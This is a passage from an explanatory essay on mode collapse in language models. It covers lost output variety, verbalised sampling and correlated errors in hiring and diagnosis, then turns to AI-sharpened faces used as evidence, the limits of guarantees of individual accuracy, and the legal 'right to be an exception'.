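| After training on checkable answers | 44.2% |

The stages always came in this order, so the table can't show what each would have done on its own. But it shows that the narrowing started before preference training. Mistral's model, which its developers say had only supervised fine-tuning, also got much worse at matching the targets. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions more tokens, mostly code, matched them slightly better than its base model, so more training isn't harmful in itself.

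Studies disagree about whether supervised fine-tuning reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that supervised fine-tuning reduced it too. They had Qwen and Llama models write stories that began with "Once upon a time", and another model labelled features such as the genre, the location and the main character's name. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but among post-trained models, the larger ones wrote less varied stories. Some of the post-trained models had also received preference training, but in the researchers' own experiments with supervised fine-tuning, variety also fell as the number of training examples increased.

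Their explanation is that the example replies are much alike and larger models imitate them more closely. This fits likelihood training, which rewards matching the examples. It could also explain why Skobelev and colleagues found that fine-tuning can correct variety that is too low or too high. They trained on the varied answers of real people, whereas model replies collected to train an assistant may contain little variety. Supervised fine-tuning passes on the variety of its examples, and optimising a reward can then narrow the output further.

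The format of a chat may also contribute. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that the fixed markers chat programs put around each message make replies more alike, even at a high temperature.

### Models can describe a mix that they don't produce

GPT-4o did far better when Jang and colleagues asked it for the whole mix at once. Whether it listed 20 draws or stated the percentages, only about 3% of the answers would have had to change. When it gave one answer per call, between 43% and 52% would have had to change, even with prompts that pointed out the bias or explained step by step how to draw at random.

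This comparison makes the model look better than it should, because the prompt had stated the percentages and GPT-4o only had to repeat them. A more informative test used 100 questions from American opinion polls. GPT-4o was given short descriptions of 100 people, based on facts such as age, education and party, and answered each question once as each person. To match the real poll, 46% of the combined answers would have had to change, compared with 22% when GPT-4o directly estimated the percentages for the whole population. Direct estimation was still more accurate on the 25 questions where its estimates were worst.

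So GPT-4o had information about how people's opinions differ that didn't appear in its individual answers. It usually gave one fixed answer for each described person. In a smaller test with 50 repetitions, 57% of person-question combinations produced the same answer every time. Real people who share six demographic traits disagree with each other much more than GPT-4o's repeated answers did.

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, found the same gap in a much smaller Qwen model. When they described a coin that should land on heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave heads a probability of 68%. Here the model favoured the rare outcome, perhaps because "heads" is a common answer to questions about ordinary coins. The best method without training removed only 19% of the error in their tests.

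They then trained the model with a reward based on groups of answers. An answer earns points if it occurs less often in the group than it should and loses points if it occurs too often. This sharply lowered the probability of heads to 4%, which is still eight times too high. The training also helped with kinds of distribution that the model hadn't practised on. But it requires a known target, and for most requests nobody knows the right mix of answers.

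### Verbalised sampling

A user can't retrain a commercial model but can change the request. In *verbalised sampling*, the method that gives Zhang and colleagues' paper its title, the user asks for several answers with a probability for each, for example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". The idea is that the model still gives its most typical reply, but the most typical reply to a request for one joke is a well-worn joke, while a typical list of five contains different ones. The user or a program can then pick one at random. The user can also ask only for answers with a probability below 10%, which produces more unusual ones.

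The table shows how varied the results were on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over several models.

| | One answer at a time | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

By this measure, asking for a list matters more than asking for probabilities. Asking for five answers without probabilities produced 59% of the improvement for stories and 89% for jokes. Human judges, however, found the plain lists of stories hardly more varied than stories requested separately, and noticed a clear difference only when the request mentioned probabilities. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, also got the most varied answers by asking for all of them in one prompt. They found that different models do best on different questions, so a user who wants variety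 might try more than one.

When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 for American states with their probabilities, the probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. When asked for just one state, the model mostly named California or Texas. In simulated conversations about giving to charity, GPT-4.1 with verbalised sampling matched the range of real donations about as well as a small model trained on such conversations, but its language was still more complex than people's.

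The method is slower because it generates five answers instead of one, and *Verbalized Sampling* reports that writing quality fell, particularly with smaller models. The method also recovers only about two-thirds of the base model's variety. Springer and colleagues found that other prompts designed to increase variety didn't fully restore it either.

The lists may also be less random than they look. When Jang and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-4o for 20 draws, it listed them in almost the same order each time. The model had constructed a list with the right proportions instead of drawing 20 times. So if thousands of people ask for five jokes and all use the first one, they may still end up with the same joke.

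### Does mode collapse explain the pull toward the average?

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) links mode collapse to the tendency to reduce a group of people to a stereotype. The link is plausible when a prompt contains little more than a group label, but less clear when the prompt describes a particular person.

Suppose that 60% of the people who fit a description give the common answer from the first table, 30% give the less common one and 10% give the rare one.

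| | Random draw from the right probabilities | After cubing the probabilities | Always the most probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 46% | 56% | 60% |
| Correct for people with the rare answer | 10% | 0.4% | 0% |

The sharpened model is more accurate about individuals overall than one that draws from the right probabilities. It is almost never right about people who give the rare answer, but restoring the variety would make it right about them only one time in ten, because it still can't identify them. The fine-tuned digital twins had the same problem, and their answers became more varied but less accurate about individuals.

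If the description reveals the unusual answer, sharpening can even help, because Zhang and colleagues' formula sharpens the probabilities the model has *after* reading the prompt. If those are 95% for the unusual answer and 5% for the usual one, cubing them and rescaling to total 100% raises the unusual answer to 99.99%. If the model gives too little weight to the description and puts the unusual answer at 40%, the same calculation lowers it to 23%. In this formula, mode collapse strengthens an existing pull toward the usual answer but doesn't create one.

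Preference training could create a pull toward the average if raters like text that is common in general, regardless of the prompt. Suppose the model assigns the unusual answer a probability of 95% based on the description, but only 1% of all people would give that answer. If the bonus depends on this 1%, the same values of a and b reduce the probability from 95% to about 0.2%. Raters who notice that a reply ignores the description will mark it down, so the pull is more likely to affect details that raters overlook or regard as errors. The reward models that gave dialect replies lower scores even after a dialect prompt may be an example.

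In the tests on code, uniform defaults and failure to adapt to unusual code occurred separately. Coding agents had nearly identical defaults but still followed unusual conventions in existing programs. The OPT models kept to ordinary Python after the function swap, even though they had no preference training.

Restoring variety sometimes recovers real differences between groups. Jang and colleagues varied the wording of the poll questions and the order of the options from one described person to the next. The share of combined answers that would have had to change fell from 46% to 36%. The correlation between the simulated and real gaps between Democrats and Republicans rose from 0.57 to 0.68. Random noise wouldn't have raised that correlation, so the model contained information about the two parties that its fixed answers didn't show.

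But parties are large groups. In one version of the experiment, the descriptions came from actual poll respondents, yet the researchers reported only how the combined answers compared with the poll, not whether each simulated person agreed with the real one. OLMo-2 would allow a more direct test. Researchers could give the model from each training stage the same detailed records of real people, then measure the spread of its answers and how well they track each person's departures from the average. If post-training causes the pull toward the average, the answers should track individuals less well after each stage. If only the spread falls, the model already lacked enough information about those people before post-training.

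## What should follow for decisions that matter to the individual?

Employers, doctors and police officers already use the output of models in decisions about people. Anyone affected by such a decision would want to know how often the model is wrong about people like them, and an overall accuracy figure is little help with that. Suppose a model is right in 96% of ordinary cases and 60% of atypical ones, and 2% of cases are atypical. For 10,000 people, the results are:

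| | People | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 9,800 | 96% | 392 |
| Atypical cases | 200 | 60% | 80 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 95.3% | 472 |

The model is ten times as likely to misjudge an atypical person as an ordinary one, but these extra errors lower its overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. A developer who wants higher overall accuracy has little reason to work on the atypical cases, because raising accuracy on ordinary cases from 96% to 97% would prevent 98 errors, while raising it on atypical cases from 60% to 96% would prevent only 72.

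### When every system fails the same person

The harm also depends on whether other systems make the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 well-qualified people each apply to ten employers, and each employer's program wrongly rejects 5% of them, for a total of 500 wrong rejections. If the programs err independently, about 600 applicants have no wrong rejections, about 11 have three or more, and practically nobody has ten. If all the employers use the same program, it wrongly rejects the same 50 people ten times.

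A pull toward the average makes shared errors more likely, because the usual answer is the obvious mistake to make about an unusual case, such as saying that a five-legged dog has four legs.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure how much failures overlap with a ratio:

homogenization = share of people whom every system fails / share expected if the systems failed independently

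If two systems each fail 5% of people and their errors are independent, both should fail the same person 0.25% of the time. If both actually fail the same 1% of people, the ratio of observed to expected overlap is 4. In experiments with American census data, this ratio was usually higher for models trained on the same people's records than for models trained on different people's records, even though their error rates were nearly identical. The overlap was greater for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that only compares groups could miss it. Building several systems on one pretrained model had mixed effects. With celebrity photographs, it produced less overlap than training each system from scratch.

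*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines real decisions by pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for 156 employers. Its programs were not generative models. Applicants played online games, and a program scored how closely their play resembled that of at least 50 people who already did the job. Somebody who would do the job well in an unusual way could therefore get a low score at every employer that used pymetrics.

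Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If the decisions had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 42%, roughly 3% would have got none. Frequent applicants may be weaker candidates, since people who find a job stop applying. A simulation with 939 randomly chosen applicants avoids this problem. Each would have got a recommendation from at least 52 of 495 programs, but they would have needed about 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

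The study doesn't test whether the games predict job performance, so some of these people may have been poor candidates for every job they applied for. Its comparison with other hiring is also weaker than it looks. The comparison relies on an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies, and the companies' rejections looked independent. The researchers had made the applications about equally attractive, so there was little reason for the same ones to fail everywhere.

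Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Some agreement is natural because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More worryingly, the more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

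Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate 60 real résumés and simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter. When 20 employers used randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. The figure would have been 75% if all the employers had used one model for the same job, and 0.3% if they had picked applicants at random. Using different models therefore leaves far fewer applicants without an interview than using one model, but still many more than random selection would. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuited to the job.

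### Does a shared program leave more people without a job?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that employers' use of the same program doesn't leave more people without a job. If 90 employers each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job whether the employers use one program or 90. Even when employers share a program, one whose first choice has already taken another job moves on to the next candidate, so rejection by one employer doesn't mean rejection by all. With 90 different programs, a candidate whom every program ranks second will still get no job if each employer hires a different first choice.

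Hedden and Raghavan think the stronger objection is that a shared program wastes information. If several programs make different errors, the errors can offset each other, and some programs may select an unfamiliar kind of candidate. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that employers can make worse hires overall when they all adopt the same program, even if it is more accurate than the alternatives for any one employer. Combining several programs into one could avoid this loss, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is practical.

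The argument about exclusion is convincing for jobs, where rejecting one candidate opens the place to another. It doesn't apply to medical diagnoses, because the number of patients who can be diagnosed correctly isn't fixed. A second opinion helps a patient only if the second model makes different mistakes. Even with jobs, it matters whether the same people lose out every year. Because the program learns only from the people it accepts, a rejected person also never gets the chance to produce the evidence that would correct it.

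### How a model's list changed doctors' diagnoses

A doctor who checks a model's output could catch errors about unusual patients. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital. Each physician diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases, first from the admission record alone, then again after seeing ten possible diagnoses from OpenAI's o1, and finally after reading the model's reasoning.

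The lists clearly helped recent graduates of specialist training and doctors from other specialties. These doctors did worse than the blood specialists before seeing the lists, but not significantly worse afterwards. The specialists didn't improve significantly. The reasoning added little to the benefit of the lists.

When the list didn't contain the right diagnosis, the odds that a physician's answer stayed the same or got worse were 46 times as high as when it did. A large difference is unsurprising, because a list without the right answer could hardly have led anyone to it. The figure also combines physicians who kept their answer with those who abandoned a better one, so it doesn't measure how often a wrong list did harm. With only 140 sets of answers, the estimate is extremely imprecise, with a plausible range from 6 to more than 5,000.

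The model's reasoning didn't help physicians recover from a wrong list. They rated wrong lists as less useful, but only after the researchers had told them the true diagnosis, so the ratings don't show that they could spot a wrong list beforehand.

### Sharpened faces in court and on social media

A program that sharpens a blurry face invents the missing detail, which makes the result dangerous as evidence. The leading American case is *State v. Puloka*, a triple-murder trial in Washington State. Resch's *When AI Invents the Pixels* describes how the defence offered a sharpened version of a ten-second phone video in 2024. The sharpened version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original, so the program had produced most of what a jury would have seen. The defence's expert didn't know what videos the developers had trained it on.

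The judge excluded the AI-enhanced video because forensic video analysts couldn't reproduce the process and didn't generally accept it. According to SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024), the judge also feared it would muddle eyewitness testimony. The jury saw the original and convicted the defendant. Resch found no published American decision that approved AI-enhanced video as trial evidence.

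Older methods of enlarging a picture calculate each new pixel from its neighbours with a fixed formula, so another analyst can repeat the calculation. Resch also cites a mathematical proof that restored images become less certain as they become more realistic, and that perfect realism at least doubles the uncertainty. There was the same doubling with the test scores, where a random draw had twice the expected squared error of the best guess.

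Police have been less careful than that court. After the shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, the FBI published grainy pictures of a suspect, and a sheriff's office in Utah posted a sharpened one as a "much clearer image". DW's *Fact check* (2025) found that the sharpened picture had unnaturally smooth skin, a watch that was not in the original and an extra person in the background. Some people later compared the invented face with the arrested man's mugshot and concluded that the FBI had the wrong man. PolitiFact reports that the sheriff's office later added a note that the picture appeared to be AI-enhanced. When another user asked for a better picture, the result looked like Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, so sharpening can also make a face resemble a famous person's.

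In January 2026, a masked US immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. People asked xAI's chatbot Grok to remove the mask, and NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that the resulting face spread online within hours. Users attached the name Steve Grove to it. PolitiFact describes the trouble this caused for a business owner with that name, and a Minneapolis newspaper had to deny that its publisher, also named Steve Grove, had any link to the agent. None of these reports describes an arrest based on a sharpened face, but they show how easily an invented face can direct suspicion at real people.

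### What the safeguards can promise

Developers can test a model separately on typical and atypical cases, but a random sample won't contain enough atypical ones. If 2% of cases are atypical, a test with 500 cases will include about ten. If the model gets six of those right, its true accuracy on atypical cases could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. Measuring it to within five percentage points takes about 370 atypical cases, which developers have to collect deliberately. Even then, the result may not hold for kinds of atypical cases that weren't in the test.

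Returning several candidates instead of one keeps less likely possibilities in view, but it helps only if the right one is on the list. In Yu and colleagues' larger test with 158 patient records, the best model's ten suggestions included the right disease for 70% of patients. Running the model again may add new candidates, since GPT-4o's lists for the same patient overlapped very little between runs, but someone then has to check them all.

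A program can also flag unusual inputs for a person to examine. Suppose it flags 80% of the atypical cases in the table above and 5% of the ordinary ones. Out of 10,000 people, it flags 160 atypical and 490 ordinary cases. If the flags are unrelated to the errors within each group and reviewers correct every error they see, they will fix about 64 of the 80 errors on atypical cases and 20 of the 392 errors on ordinary ones. They would examine only 6.5% of all cases, so this seems worthwhile when a mistake could seriously harm someone.

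But some people are unusual in ways the input doesn't show. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a computer science department that admits graduate students based on their grades and undergraduate subject. The department may overlook an applicant who studied something else but has relevant work experience. No flag based on grades and subject could distinguish that applicant from others with the same record, so the remedy is to ask for more information.

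For edits, summaries and sharpened pictures, the simplest safeguard is to keep the original beside the new version. This preserves the unusual detail and lets anyone with doubts look it up, as the jury in *Puloka* could, although a busy reader may not. Software could help by marking where a rewrite changes a number, a name or a qualification. This safeguard isn't available for predictions, because they have no original to keep.

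Human review works best when reviewers have evidence of their own. Face recognition illustrates the risk when they don't. These programs search for a matching photograph instead of generating a face, but officers review their output in much the same way. ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* describes how a program matched Robert Dillon to grainy surveillance pictures of a suspect more than 300 miles from his home. A restaurant employee then chose his photograph from a lineup, and the police arrested him. The employee's choice added little evidence, because the program had selected Dillon for looking like the suspect, and that resemblance could easily mislead a witness too.

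In Britain, police held Alvi Choudhury for almost ten hours after a false match. His solicitor, Iain Gould, writes in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (2026) that the officers who reviewed the match "saw the generic, not the individual", noticing only that both men looked Asian. Gould is not a neutral source, but he also reports that the officers who met Choudhury in person quickly agreed that he wasn't the suspect, so better evidence corrected the mistake. According to Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI*, at least 15 American police departments arrested people after a match without any independent evidence, in most cases breaking the departments' own rules.

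A reviewer should therefore judge the case before seeing the model's output, as Yu and colleagues' physicians did, and then check any disagreement against information the model didn't use.

### Why nobody can guarantee accuracy for every individual

A model could also give a range instead of a single prediction, with a guarantee that the range is usually right. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who tells a patient to expect a drug to lower their blood pressure by 10 to 15 mmHg. A method called *split conformal prediction* can produce such ranges from any model, however bad:

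1. Train the model on some of the past patients.
2. Have it predict the results of 999 other patients, and record how far off each prediction was.
3. Sort these errors and take the 950th smallest, say 8 mmHg.
4. For a new patient, report the model's prediction plus or minus 8.

If the new patient comes from the same population, their error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the range has at least a 95% chance of being right. But that probability is an average over all patients. Barber and colleagues point out that the ranges could be wrong for *every* patient under 25 if they were right often enough for everybody else.

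A patient wants a range with a 95% chance of containing the outcome for somebody with exactly their age, symptoms and family history. Earlier researchers proved that no method can guarantee this for every possible population and still give useful ranges. When people's measurements hardly ever match exactly, the ranges would have to be infinitely wide on average. The data contain nobody exactly like the patient, so ruling out a completely different response would require further assumptions. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites similar proofs for the seemingly easier task of estimating the average outcome for such a person.

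Barber and colleagues asked whether it would help to protect only groups that make up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to do this is to widen the ranges until they are right 99.5% of the time overall. Even if all the errors fell on a single group of that size, the ranges would be wrong for only 5% of its members. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better if it has to protect every possible group of that size. To protect every group of 2%, the crude method would need ranges that are right 99.9% of the time.

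Useful guarantees are possible for groups chosen in advance. A hospital could carry out steps 2 to 4 separately for patients under 25, and would need at least 19 of them for a 95% guarantee. The guarantee would then cover young patients as a group, but the method could still fail for a particular kind of young patient.

Another option is to assume that similar patients respond similarly. With enough data, researchers can then get close to a guarantee for each individual. But this assumption is least safe for atypical patients, because the most similar people in the data may not be very similar to them.

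### The right to be an exception

If nobody can guarantee accuracy for every individual, the question becomes what a decision-maker owes to people whom the model may have misjudged. Cen and Raghavan propose a legal right to be an exception to a data-driven rule. Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. Every rule learned from data is wrong for some people.
2. Nobody can identify all these people in advance, because anyone who could would simply correct the rule.
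3. They are exceptions through no fault of their own. A little more training data or a slightly different training goal can change who they are.
4. High accuracy is an average, so it doesn't show that the rule suits a particular person.
5. The more a decision could harm someone, the more care the decision-maker owes that person.

"The Right to Be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule" concludes that a decision-maker shouldn't presume that a rule fits the person in question. Before making a decision that could seriously harm someone, the decision-maker has to consider how much relevant information about that person the rule uses and how much uncertainty remains. If there is too much uncertainty, the decision-maker should choose the less harmful option.

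More information about a person isn't always enough to justify a decision about them. Cen and Raghavan imagine a program that uses everything known about a newborn to predict whether the child will ever commit murder. Hardly anyone would accept locking the child up on that basis, because so much that will affect the child's life hasn't happened yet. Adding details can also increase uncertainty, since fewer past cases will match them all.

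The right doesn't require proof that the rule made a mistake. A judge who sentenced people by tossing a coin would wrong all of them, even if some of the sentences happened to be correct. A careful decision can also respect the right and turn out to be mistaken.

The fifth premise has a precedent in American law. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a court has to consider the individual offender and the circumstances of the crime. Cen and Raghavan think a Wisconsin court failed to apply this idea in 2016, when it upheld Eric Loomis's sentence. The sentencing court had consulted a risk score whose method was a trade secret. The higher court defended the score's use of gender partly because it improved accuracy, but better accuracy on average doesn't show that the score was suitable for Loomis.

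Human judges use averages too. A judge who refuses bail because people with similar records often fail to appear is treating the defendant as a typical member of a group. Cen and Raghavan accept this, but argue that a program can repeat its mistake about the same person quickly and in many places, while different people tend to make different mistakes. They add that a program's reasons are harder to discover and question.

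This reply is only partly convincing. The hiring studies support the claim that programs' errors fall on the same people, but they don't show that human errors are much more scattered. Hiring managers who share a prejudice will also reject the same applicants. And in *Woodson*, legislators had written the rule and human judges had to apply it. The right is therefore easier to defend as a limit on applying any rule mechanically, whether a person or a program applies it.

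Many decisions have no harmless option. Refusing bail harms the defendant, but granting it may harm a victim. Treating a patient for a rare disease they don't have can be as dangerous as missing one they do have. In such cases, the rule "choose the less harmful option" is little help, and the best a decision-maker can do is gather more evidence first.

### Which legal duties apply?

The European Union's AI Act treats AI used in hiring as high-risk by default, along with several other uses that affect people's rights. Providers of high-risk systems will have to give information about accuracy, including for specific groups where appropriate, and design their systems so that people can oversee them. These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws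 regulate (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

With some exceptions, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and rest solely on automated processing. The right therefore doesn't cover a decision in which a person genuinely weighs the model's output.

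In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Investigators may look more closely at an employer if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant. Averaging across positions can also hide disparities. Across all pymetrics applications, the programs recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which easily passes this test. But Bommasani and colleagues found that 10.6% of positions failed it for Black applicants when each position was examined separately, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

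New York City requires bias audits of hiring programs, but its guidance lets a vendor pool data from several employers, which can hide this kind of difference. The future of the federal test is also uncertain because a 2025 executive order called into question whether employers should be liable for unequal results without intentional discrimination.

Title VII protects people as members of particular groups, so it doesn't help someone who is unusual in another way. Cen and Raghavan would adapt its procedure for such people. A rejected applicant would first have to show that the employer hadn't properly considered the possible harm, the information about the applicant or the remaining uncertainty. The employer could answer that a better process would cost too much or unduly harm others, and the applicant could still win by proposing a better process that avoids both problems.
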